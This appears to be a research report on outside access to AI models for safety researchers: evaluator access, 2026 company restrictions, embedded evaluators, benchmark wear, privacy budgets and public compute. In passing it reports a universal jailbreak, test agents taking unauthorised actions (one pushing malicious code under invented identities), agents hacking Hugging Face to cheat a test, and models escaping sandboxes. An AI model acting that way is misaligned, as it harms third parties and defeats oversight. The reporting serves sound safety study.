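Access to a developer's information can be valuable even without access to its model. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. More GPUs or API credit would not have enabled an outsider to do this review.

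Time limits the value of the other two, because a team that needs a month to build its tools can do little with five days of white-box access. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI models, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

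A longer testing window adds delay, and the company may change the model during testing, so evaluators also need to see the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works on almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not check this because it was unable to test the final configuration properly.

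### How companies restricted access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The company said the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* reports that about 50 trusted organisations received access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, to vetted users only.

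Organisations left out of the Mythos programme lobbied for two months to get in, and by early June Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. The number of Mythos users rose about fourfold because Anthropic chose to admit more. OpenAI was also vetting defenders for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. Both companies selected people who could find and fix security flaws, which suited the purpose but did little for researchers who study why models deceive their users.

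Fable 5, released on 9 June, was open to everyone but limited by subject. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests and passed most questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into another model. Users saw a notice each time. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, an Anthropic executive says the company was deliberately conservative at launch, so the filters would also catch some legitimate scientific and security work.

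Under a fourth restriction, Anthropic would covertly make Fable 5's answers less effective if a request seemed to be about developing frontier language models, such as building the software to train one across many machines. It might alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or use a lightly retrained version. Anthropic didn't want to speed up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. It disclosed the restriction in the system card, a long safety document published with the model, but not in the launch announcement. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage in full.

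Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These percentages are a poor measure of the burden on the people affected. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening roughly 30% or more of their requests. The true share is probably smaller, because they are probably heavier users than average.

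Critics protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several, including Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, and Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI. Howard objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Safety researchers had a more practical problem, because most of them rely on AI coding tools and much of their work, including interpretability and safer training methods, uses the same code and techniques as frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their projects would trigger the restriction, so they hesitated to use Fable at all.

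Hidden limits also make measurements unreliable. If Fable 5 does badly when a researcher asks it to debug a training program, the researcher can't know whether the model lacks the skill or Anthropic has interfered. If the model openly refused, the researcher would at least know that the result was missing.

Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, with flagged requests now to be sent visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can target requests more narrowly. Researchers would therefore know when their requests were flagged, but could expect more false alarms. One user reported being switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 while trying to correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning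 paper.

Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored it. An interruption like this can halt a study of a closed model halfway through, but a group with its own copy of an open-weight model can continue.

In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had said that government researchers received models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. Mythos 5.1 initially went only to selected American organisations, but that rule alone doesn't explain the decision, because AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 under a similar one. AISI and Anthropic continued to work together, and a later review could still find problems, but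 an evaluator who sees a model only after release can't get its safeguards changed beforehand. Money and expertise don't guarantee access, since AISI had public funding, expert staff and a long relationship with the company.

### Why companies hold back, and the replies

The risk of misuse is the best-supported reason for restricting access to the strongest models. Attackers can break into computers using the same ability that lets defenders find flaws, and a version without safeguards is useful to both. But a vetted safety researcher is a much smaller risk than the general public, so misuse is a better reason to vet people who want access than to exclude all outsiders.

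Outside tests have also gone wrong by accident. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended limits of a test at two outside partners. Ticong reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer, but a human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the company's cyber safeguards.

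These incidents justify stricter containment, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened its own. They are a weaker argument for keeping the tests inside the companies, because the companies have had similar accidents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Claude models had also escaped from Anthropic's test environments into other organisations' systems.

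Companies also worry about trade secrets. Even grey-box access can reveal more than a company intended, since outsiders have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that banks, drug makers and other industries already let in auditors under confidentiality agreements, with temporary accounts and records of every file opened. AI companies could also use structured access, which lets outsiders run approved operations on a model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

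METR (2026) describes similar precautions that it takes as an evaluator. It checks the backgrounds of new staff, trains them with mock questioning on sensitive topics, and lets only the people evaluating a model see its responses. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026, though the key was for public models and METR believes no sensitive information leaked.

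The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a serious leak, the company's yearly risk would be about 1% with ten people and about 63% with 1,000. One researcher's use of the weights leaves them intact for everyone else, but each person admitted takes up part of the risk the company is willing to accept. Structured access helps by reducing what any one person could leak.

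Charnock and colleagues add that companies already arrange outside assessments when no law requires them, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. This inference is rather weak. The voluntary assessments suggest that companies benefit from the access they have chosen to give, but companies may have stopped there because deeper access would have more drawbacks than benefits for them. Deeper access might still benefit the public overall, since the public bears much of the risk from an unsafe model.

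### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman soon pledged that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that no uniform rules cover this work, so each evaluator has to negotiate with a far more powerful company.

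Anthropic did more than OpenAI to meet its pledge. On 15 October, it announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly like those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR may tell readers if it thinks a redaction is unjustified.

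METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's scheme. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at a lab should assess it. METR has less of a conflict of interest. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies do provide access and tokens. Its finding against Anthropic's risk report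 is also some evidence that it will publish criticism.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
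| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI is offering assessors substantial access, though less than an employee has. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering, where an evaluation needs them, source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before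 having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standard for such work exists yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Restrictions on conversations with employees matter because employees know which problems the documents leave out. Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers that it refused. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and thezvi considers checking this a primary task of an embedded evaluator.

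Employees may also be cautious about what they tell visitors. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings may make its remaining staff hesitate to tell a visitor about a problem.

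Short visits limited an earlier investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. More days or more people would have helped, and OpenAI controlled the number of days.

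Very few people get access through embedding. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have 12 members in total, about 2% of the 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount. The other assessors add to that number, but they are also small teams working on questions agreed with a company. Money could pay for more evaluators, and METR alone secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But one METR staff member has argued that companies' willingness to share access and information limits such work more than METR's own capacity or expertise does.

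### Whom the other schemes reach

Most safety researchers will never be embedded evaluators. For them, the relevant schemes relieve different shortages.

| Scheme | Who can benefit | What it relieves |
|---|---|---|
| Free API credits | Researchers who apply, potentially many | The price of black-box access |
| Fellowships at companies | Small groups chosen by the company | Mainly lack of mentoring, money and compute |
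| Employee-level access for a single project | A few outsiders, case by case | Withheld models and internals |
| Structured access to closed models | So far, mostly selected evaluators | Withheld internals, without release of the weights |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Academics who study open models | Compute for running large models |
| Legal protection for good-faith testing | Potentially anyone with an account | Fear of suspension or a lawsuit |
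| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators of models from companies that sign | Too little time, access and information |

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give researchers free API credit. These programmes can reach many people because the company only has to check an application and add credit to an account. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per applicant, which would cover about a seventh of the 200,000-call study at Fable 5's prices. Credits help students and small groups most. They don't include access to a model's internals, and researchers who use them face the same subject restrictions as any other customer.

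Fellowships often don't provide inside access. Anthropic designed its fellows' programme around open models and public APIs, so its fellows get a mentor and a compute budget rather than unrestricted access to the company's systems. Because mentors are in short supply, this can still be more useful to a newcomer than inside access.

A few experienced outsiders have received much more access. One Redwood Research employee became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access for a study of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. The researcher had already done nearly all of the project outside the company. The new access let the researcher repeat some experiments in better and simpler ways and add others. This is a smaller gain than advocates of access sometimes suggest, but the gain might be larger for a project that can't start without the model's internals.

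This arrangement lets people study a company's models without joining its staff, but it doesn't make them fully independent, because someone who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften their criticism. The researcher accepted that any work that depends on a company's goodwill has this problem, whether or not the company pays. Giving access automatically to everyone who meets published criteria would weaken that incentive.

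Structured access could serve far more people than visits to an office, because one interface can handle many users. But secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where people can analyse data without seeing all of it, still require everyone involved to be online at once. The tools must also become more efficient to handle very large models reliably.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project based at Northeastern University, already lets researchers inspect and alter the internal activity of large open-weight models on shared machines. This saves them from paying for enough GPUs to run the models themselves. A company could offer a similar service for its closed models without releasing the weights. It would have to watch for users trying to reconstruct the model, and because the service would need GPUs, researchers could start to crowd each other out.

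Giving researchers legal protection uses very little of a company's capacity. Researchers who test safeguards may break the terms of service by doing their job. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit using its services to develop competing products, and give training any machine-learning model as an example. In 2024, several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. Honest testers are hard to tell from attackers who claim to be testers, since both may send the same prompts. Rules on reporting flaws privately can help, and the promise need not cover anyone who uses a flaw to do harm.

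The EU Code is the only scheme in the table that sets a general expectation of access before release. Its main weakness is the word "appropriate", which it explains with phrases such as "best practice" and "the state of the art". Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, though this is their interpretation, not an EU ruling. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for major jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. The Code also covers only evaluations of a particular model's risks, so it doesn't entitle a researcher with a general question about deception to access.

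All these schemes assume that the model is still available. Charnock and colleagues stress that other researchers need continued access to the same version, even after the developer has replaced it, to repeat an evaluation independently. Once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside can rerun the experiments on it, and only stored transcripts remain. Storing old weights costs almost nothing, but keeping an old model ready to answer requests takes GPUs that could serve newer ones, so the company has a reason to end public access. It could still bring the model back for a week when enough researchers have asked to use it.

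## In what sense can research data be used up?

When a company retires a model, any number of researchers can still study its stored transcripts. Economists usually think of data this way. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) call data non-rival because many firms can use the same medical records or driving data at once.

Safety researchers can reuse most of their data, such as examples for fine-tuning, without using it up. But test questions stop giving trustworthy scores if people use them too often, experts have limited time to make and check data, and researchers can query private records only so many times before the answers expose somebody.

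### How test sets wear out

A held-out test set consists of questions that people keep out of training and public view, so that scores on it show how a model handles unfamiliar problems. Leakage spoils the test set when questions or answers get into a model's training data, because the model can then score well from memory. Adaptive reuse can spoil it even without a leak. Researchers test a model, change it in response to the score, and test it again. After many rounds, some of the changes they have kept suit those particular questions only by luck, so the score has risen more than the model's ability.

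*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes contests to build predictive models on the site Kaggle. Entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on one test set. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on a second set that nobody has used, and the comparison often reveals that entrants had fitted their models to quirks of the first.

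The speed of this wear depends on how people choose their questions. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, each of which a model gets right or wrong, and a "question" asks what share of all such items a given model would get right. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use a standard bound on how far a score on a sample can stray from the truth. If m questions each rely on n items, then with at least 95% confidence every answer is within

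τ = √[ln(2m/0.05) / 2n]

of the true value.

| How researchers ask | Items behind each answer | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 100 questions, all fixed in advance | 1,000 | 6.4 points |
| Five batches of 20, with fresh items for each batch | 200 | 14 points |
| 100 questions chosen in turn, with fresh items for each | 10 | 64 points |

Questions fixed in advance can all use the same 1,000 items, and asking 99 more widens the margin of error by only about two points. If researchers choose each question after seeing earlier answers, the formula for that margin no longer covers items they have already used. The textbook solution is to use fresh items for every question, which leaves ten per question and a margin of 64 points. That margin is useless, because a guess of 50% is never off by more than 50 points. Reducing it to 6.4 points would take 100,000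 items. Working in batches is a compromise, because researchers use earlier results only to choose the next batch of questions.

The bound is conservative, since the usual approximation for a single question gives a margin of about three points rather than 4.3. Reusing items also does little harm if researchers hardly change their models in response to the scores. But Dwork and colleagues show in a simulation that an ordinary procedure can go badly wrong. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could truly predict the label more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked best in training. The resulting model scored over 63% on the test set, although a set that large should be accurate to within 1.4 points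 for a single question. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the test set to pick the attributes.

A test set is therefore more like a fishery than a computing cluster is, because overuse damages it permanently. Groups also wear out test sets for one another, since a team that builds on methods reported to score well is adapting to the same items, even if it has never run the test itself.

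### Making a test set last

Much of the damage comes from telling researchers more about the test set than they need to know. In Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, researchers never see the test set and submit questions to a program that has access to it. The program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two are close, say within four points, it returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that the model has not overfitted much. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that researchers can't work out the exact test score by probing near it.

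With this method, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation it prevented almost all overfitting to the test set, but with looser settings than the mathematical proof requires. For the example of 100 questions and a 6.4-point margin, the proof requires more than three million items even with a budget of one, compared with 100,000 if every question used fresh items. The guarantee becomes useful only with far more questions, so for a typical benchmark the method is just a sensible precaution. A simpler method from the 2014 paper adds random noise to every answer. The number of items it needs grows somewhat faster than the square root of the number of questions. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 takes about 28 times as many items, whereas fresh items for every question would take at least 100 times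 as many.

When groups share a Thresholdout budget, a careless group that submits one overfitted model after another can use it up for everyone. An organiser could give each group its own allowance, but groups would then have a reason to register twice.

### A benchmark that leaked

None of this helps once the questions are public. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI published it in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects, whose programmers had already posted the solution online. OpenAI considers progress in coding important to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, so an inflated score could distort safety decisions as well as marketing.

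OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

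Memory also seems to have raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the problem statement alone. The hidden tests for one task depended on a setting that the statement did not explicitly require, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which software version introduced that setting. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of a typical score came from exposure, so older results are hard to correct.

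The benchmark also had a fault that was not caused by use. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

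Leakage differs somewhat from crowding, because a company that trains on the test questions makes only its own models' scores unreliable. A rival that filtered the questions out could still use the test. In practice, many companies train on the same public code, so publishing the questions once can spoil the test for most of them. Benchmark authors therefore face a choice that ordinary dataset authors do not. Publishing the questions lets anyone check them for faults, but it also means they can end up in training data. Keeping them private protects the scores, but outsiders must then trust whoever runs the test.

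### Expert time

Replacing a used-up test set takes people who know the subject. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in all, and kept 500. The later audit, in which at least six engineers examined each problem, took at least 828 more reviews. Assuming a review takes half an hour and an engineer costs $100 an hour, the first round cost about $255,000, or roughly $510 for each problem kept.

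Only one group can use a given hour of an expert's time, but any number of groups can usually use what the expert produces, such as a labelled example. The exceptions are tasks that need fresh judgement each time. OpenAI recommends privately written tests such as its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the answers, so every new model takes up more of the reviewers' time. Red-teaming is similar, since a company that changes its safeguards needs people to attack the new version.

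Timing people on long tasks is especially expensive. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Calculating it requires knowing how long people take, but METR has measured human times for only a few of its tasks of eight hours or more and has to estimate the rest. At the same assumed $100 an hour, timing three people on an eight-hour task would cost $2,400. A 40-hour task would cost $12,000, and thirty such tasks would cost $360,000. The true cost would be higher because some people give up or fail. The same person also can't be timed twice on a task, since they already know the solution.

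These costs rise as models improve, because tests need longer tasks to still challenge them. For most work, the obstacle is the price rather than competition from other safety researchers, since plenty of software engineers will work for a fee and safety researchers hire only a small fraction of them. Crowding is more likely where few people are qualified, as with specialists in dangerous viruses or the most skilled attackers of AI safeguards. AI companies want the same people and can usually pay more.

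AI can do part of the work. In its search for leaked answers, OpenAI had a model rate the transcripts and people review the worst examples. This reduces the expert time needed, but an expert still has to check whether the model's ratings are right.

### Privacy budgets

Records of how people use AI systems could help safety researchers learn how often users ask for dangerous help, or how often a model encourages a delusion. These records also contain health problems, family quarrels and trade secrets. Removing names doesn't solve the privacy problem, and neither does publishing only totals. If a researcher asks how many users in a town discussed suicide, then asks the same about everyone except one resident, the difference between the answers reveals whether that resident did. Dwork and colleagues cite a more general result, that someone who asks for enough exact counts can reconstruct nearly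 the whole dataset.

Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each answer, so that one person's record has little effect on the answers. For a privacy limit ε (epsilon), changing one record can alter the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 1.11 when ε = 0.1. The limits add up across answers, so two answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined limit of 0.2.

Suppose a company limits the total privacy loss for a set of usage records to ε = 1, and each count uses 0.1. The company can then answer ten questions from the records. If two research groups ask five each, a third group gets nothing, even though the company still has every record. A standard way of adding noise makes each count wrong by about ten people on average, which hardly matters if the true figure is 5,000. The company could instead allow 100 questions at 0.01 each, but the average error would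 rise to about 100 people.

Groups can avoid some of this rivalry by publishing what they learn. Once the company has released a noisy answer, anyone can analyse it further with no additional loss of privacy, whereas two groups that separately ask the same question use up the privacy budget twice. A shared list of questions would save part of that budget, much as fixing questions in advance saves test items. The two cases are similar because Thresholdout also relies on differential privacy. If no single test item affects the answers much, researchers can't fit their models to particular items.

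The size of the budget is a choice, however. Companies could permit more questions if their users accepted more risk or if new users added records.

Withholding data differs from rationing a privacy budget. If a company answers no questions about its records, no researcher would gain if another stopped asking. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data because they fear competitors would use the data to displace them, even when society would gain from wider use. Companies that refuse access may cite privacy out of sincere concern, convenience or both. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold test results or records of a company's own AI agents, which may contain little about customers.

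### What happens when more researchers get data

*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) measured what economists did when the US Census Bureau made its existing data easier to use. The data were confidential records about people and firms, and researchers had to work on them at a secure site. Between 1994 and 2019, the number of these sites grew to 31. The study compared economists whose universities gained a site with similar economists elsewhere. Having a site on campus raised use of the data by 116–118% of the average, and the economists published about 18% more papers in top outlets.

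Part of that gain came from people who never used the records themselves. They had colleagues who did, or cited papers based on them, and moved towards similar topics and methods. Counting only direct users would therefore understate the benefit of a secure site. The number of papers using the data remained small, though. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) report in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* that most users are still established researchers at prestigious institutions.

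The other study concerns Landsat, a NASA programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 a private operator charged $4,400 per image and banned sharing. The government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) compares parts of the Earth's surface that had many clear images in 1985 with parts that had few, because cheaper access should matter more where there were more images to buy. Papers about the areas with many images increased by a factor of three relative to papers about the other areas, and highly cited papers by a factor of six. Highly cited papers were extremely rare to begin with, so the sixfold increase is less impressive than it sounds.

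Most of the growth came from scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries. Papers by newcomers to Landsat were also 15% more likely than those by existing users to cover a place nobody had studied with the images before. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that permission to share may have mattered more than the price cut. Sharing was possible because a satellite image, unlike a test question, stays just as useful when more people see it.

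The factor of three counts only papers that used Landsat, while the 18% from the census study covers everything the economists published in top outlets, so the two aren't comparable. The closer comparison is with use of the census data, which roughly doubled. Both studies suggest that withholding data can hold back a substantial amount of research, but neither shows how much more AI safety research would come from opening usage records.

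Since 2025, safety researchers have received some data that anyone can download and some that only a few people can see. Wen and colleagues published the datasets from their weak-to-strong experiments. Anthropic's Economic Index provides statistics on the kinds of work people do with Claude, but not the conversations themselves. The training data that OpenAI has offered its outside assessors are at the restricted end. A secure site like those of the Census Bureau would fall in between, because approved researchers could analyze detailed records to answer their own questions but couldn't take copies away.

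## What have public and charitable computing programmes achieved?

Since 2023, governments and charities have tried to relieve the shortage of computing power by giving researchers free computing time. The two largest programmes, run nationally in the United States and the United Kingdom, serve science in general, while a few much smaller ones serve only AI safety. The two national programmes have together supported more than 1,200 projects, but most of the results reported so far are counts of users or the users' own opinions.

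The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, distinguishes several kinds of public scheme. Some governments pay for supercomputers that researchers share. Others give researchers vouchers or subsidies to spend with commercial providers. Each new user of a shared supercomputer leaves fewer hours for the others, as on a university cluster. Researchers with vouchers rent from a market so large that they barely affect one another's access, though each voucher leaves less money for later applicants.

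### The American pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computing, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and more than 25 companies have taken part. In September 2026, the news site MeriTalk reported that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. Allen and Taufer count about 900 "research teams and educators" in its first two and a half years, which ended around July 2026, before MeriTalk's report. Their higher figure probably includes people who used the resource for teaching.

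Eight hundred projects in 32 months is about 25 a month, spread over many sciences. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025, though from authors all over the world. The NAIRR pilot is too small to have changed the position of most American AI researchers, but it could have mattered a great deal to those it reached. Neither total separates out safety projects or includes people who applied and failed, so we can't tell from them how much of the capacity went to safety or how much demand the pilot left unmet.

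In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its staff will run the national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. The centre should make existing capacity easier to use, but the number of GPU-hours will depend mainly on what those organisations contribute.

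A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR permanently, but MeriTalk reported in September that it still lacked permanent status. NSF's older programme, ACCESS, approves small requests quickly and reviews large ones competitively. Its current funding award ends in 2027. A researcher planning a three-year project can't be sure that either programme will continue on its present terms.

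It is too early to tell whether NAIRR has spread access more widely. Universities in the top research tier had about 71% of the users of national machines, but these figures end in 2023, before the pilot began.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with a £250 million investment and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation of this first stage that the government commissioned from the consultants London Economics. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. The vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access.

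The evaluators also praised the speed of the set-up, which was much faster than is usual for government infrastructure. The speed is fairly easy to check, but the benefits are harder to assess, because the evidence is a survey in which recipients of free machine time said whether it had been useful. Some would have rented GPUs or used a university cluster without the free time, and "innovation" is a very broad term. The survey also had no comparison group, unlike the study of the US Census Bureau's secure data sites.

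A companion report's central estimate is that British public spending on AI computing yields an economic return of six pounds for every pound spent. We can learn little from this figure about how much research the machines made possible, and even less about safety research.

#### How much time there is to share

Isambard-AI has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, a number that did not change between July 2025 and April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, 2026). The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives the same number and identifies the chips as GH200s, each of which combines one GPU with an ordinary processor. If every chip ran continuously for a year, Isambard-AI would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours. The real figure must be lower, because machines need maintenance and scheduling jobs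 leaves some chips idle.

Dawn had about 1,024 Intel chips, and hours on them are not comparable with hours on other types of chip. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a machine called Zenith at Cambridge instead.

In *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) valued a prize of 160,000 AIRR GPU-hours at more than £500,000, or a little over £3 an hour. The table applies that rate to several larger amounts.

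| Amount | GPU-hours | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest request allowed in the 2026 open call | 50,000 | £160,000 |
| Largest request allowed in the open call | 1.4 million | £4.4 million |
| Whole budget of the open call | 8 million | £25 million |
| Most that Isambard-AI could supply in a year | 47.7 million | £150 million |
| Start-ups' requests in three months | over 67 million | over £200 million |

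The last row comes from Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Sovereign AI is a government-backed fund that invests in start-ups and gives them time on the AIRR. It received more than 200 applications in its first three months. Granting them all would have taken Isambard-AI's full capacity for about 17 months.

Those requests exaggerate the need to some extent, because applicants have little reason to be modest when the compute is free. The average request is for about 335,000 GPU-hours, or 38 chips running for a year. Sovereign AI could also turn most requests down, but in June 2026 it announced that it was doubling the compute available to start-ups. The number of chips at Bristol had not changed by April, so other users will lose time unless new machines provide the extra compute.

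London Economics' evaluation found that the AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied. By the end of that period, the evaluators already saw signs of strain, which they attributed to further allocations, especially those through Sovereign AI.

#### Who can get in

Researchers in universities, companies and public bodies could apply for computing time through a separate competition, which closed in July 2026. The UK government's *AI open access call* limits projects to six or twelve months and requires academic ones to have a leader who is at least a lecturer or equivalent. Applicants must show that they have used GPUs before and that their progress depends on getting more. This discourages waste, but it also favours people who already have some GPUs.

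The call's budget would cover 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Even the smallest award, 50,000 GPU-hours, is far more than most safety studies use. It would be enough to repeat the tool-use study more than 500 times, at about 90 GPU-hours each. It would also cover the largest training run in the data-poisoning experiments, which took an estimated 45,000 hours on older, slower chips. The open call is designed for work on a scale that few safety researchers have attempted, but researchers with smaller projects can use the AIRR's Gateway route.

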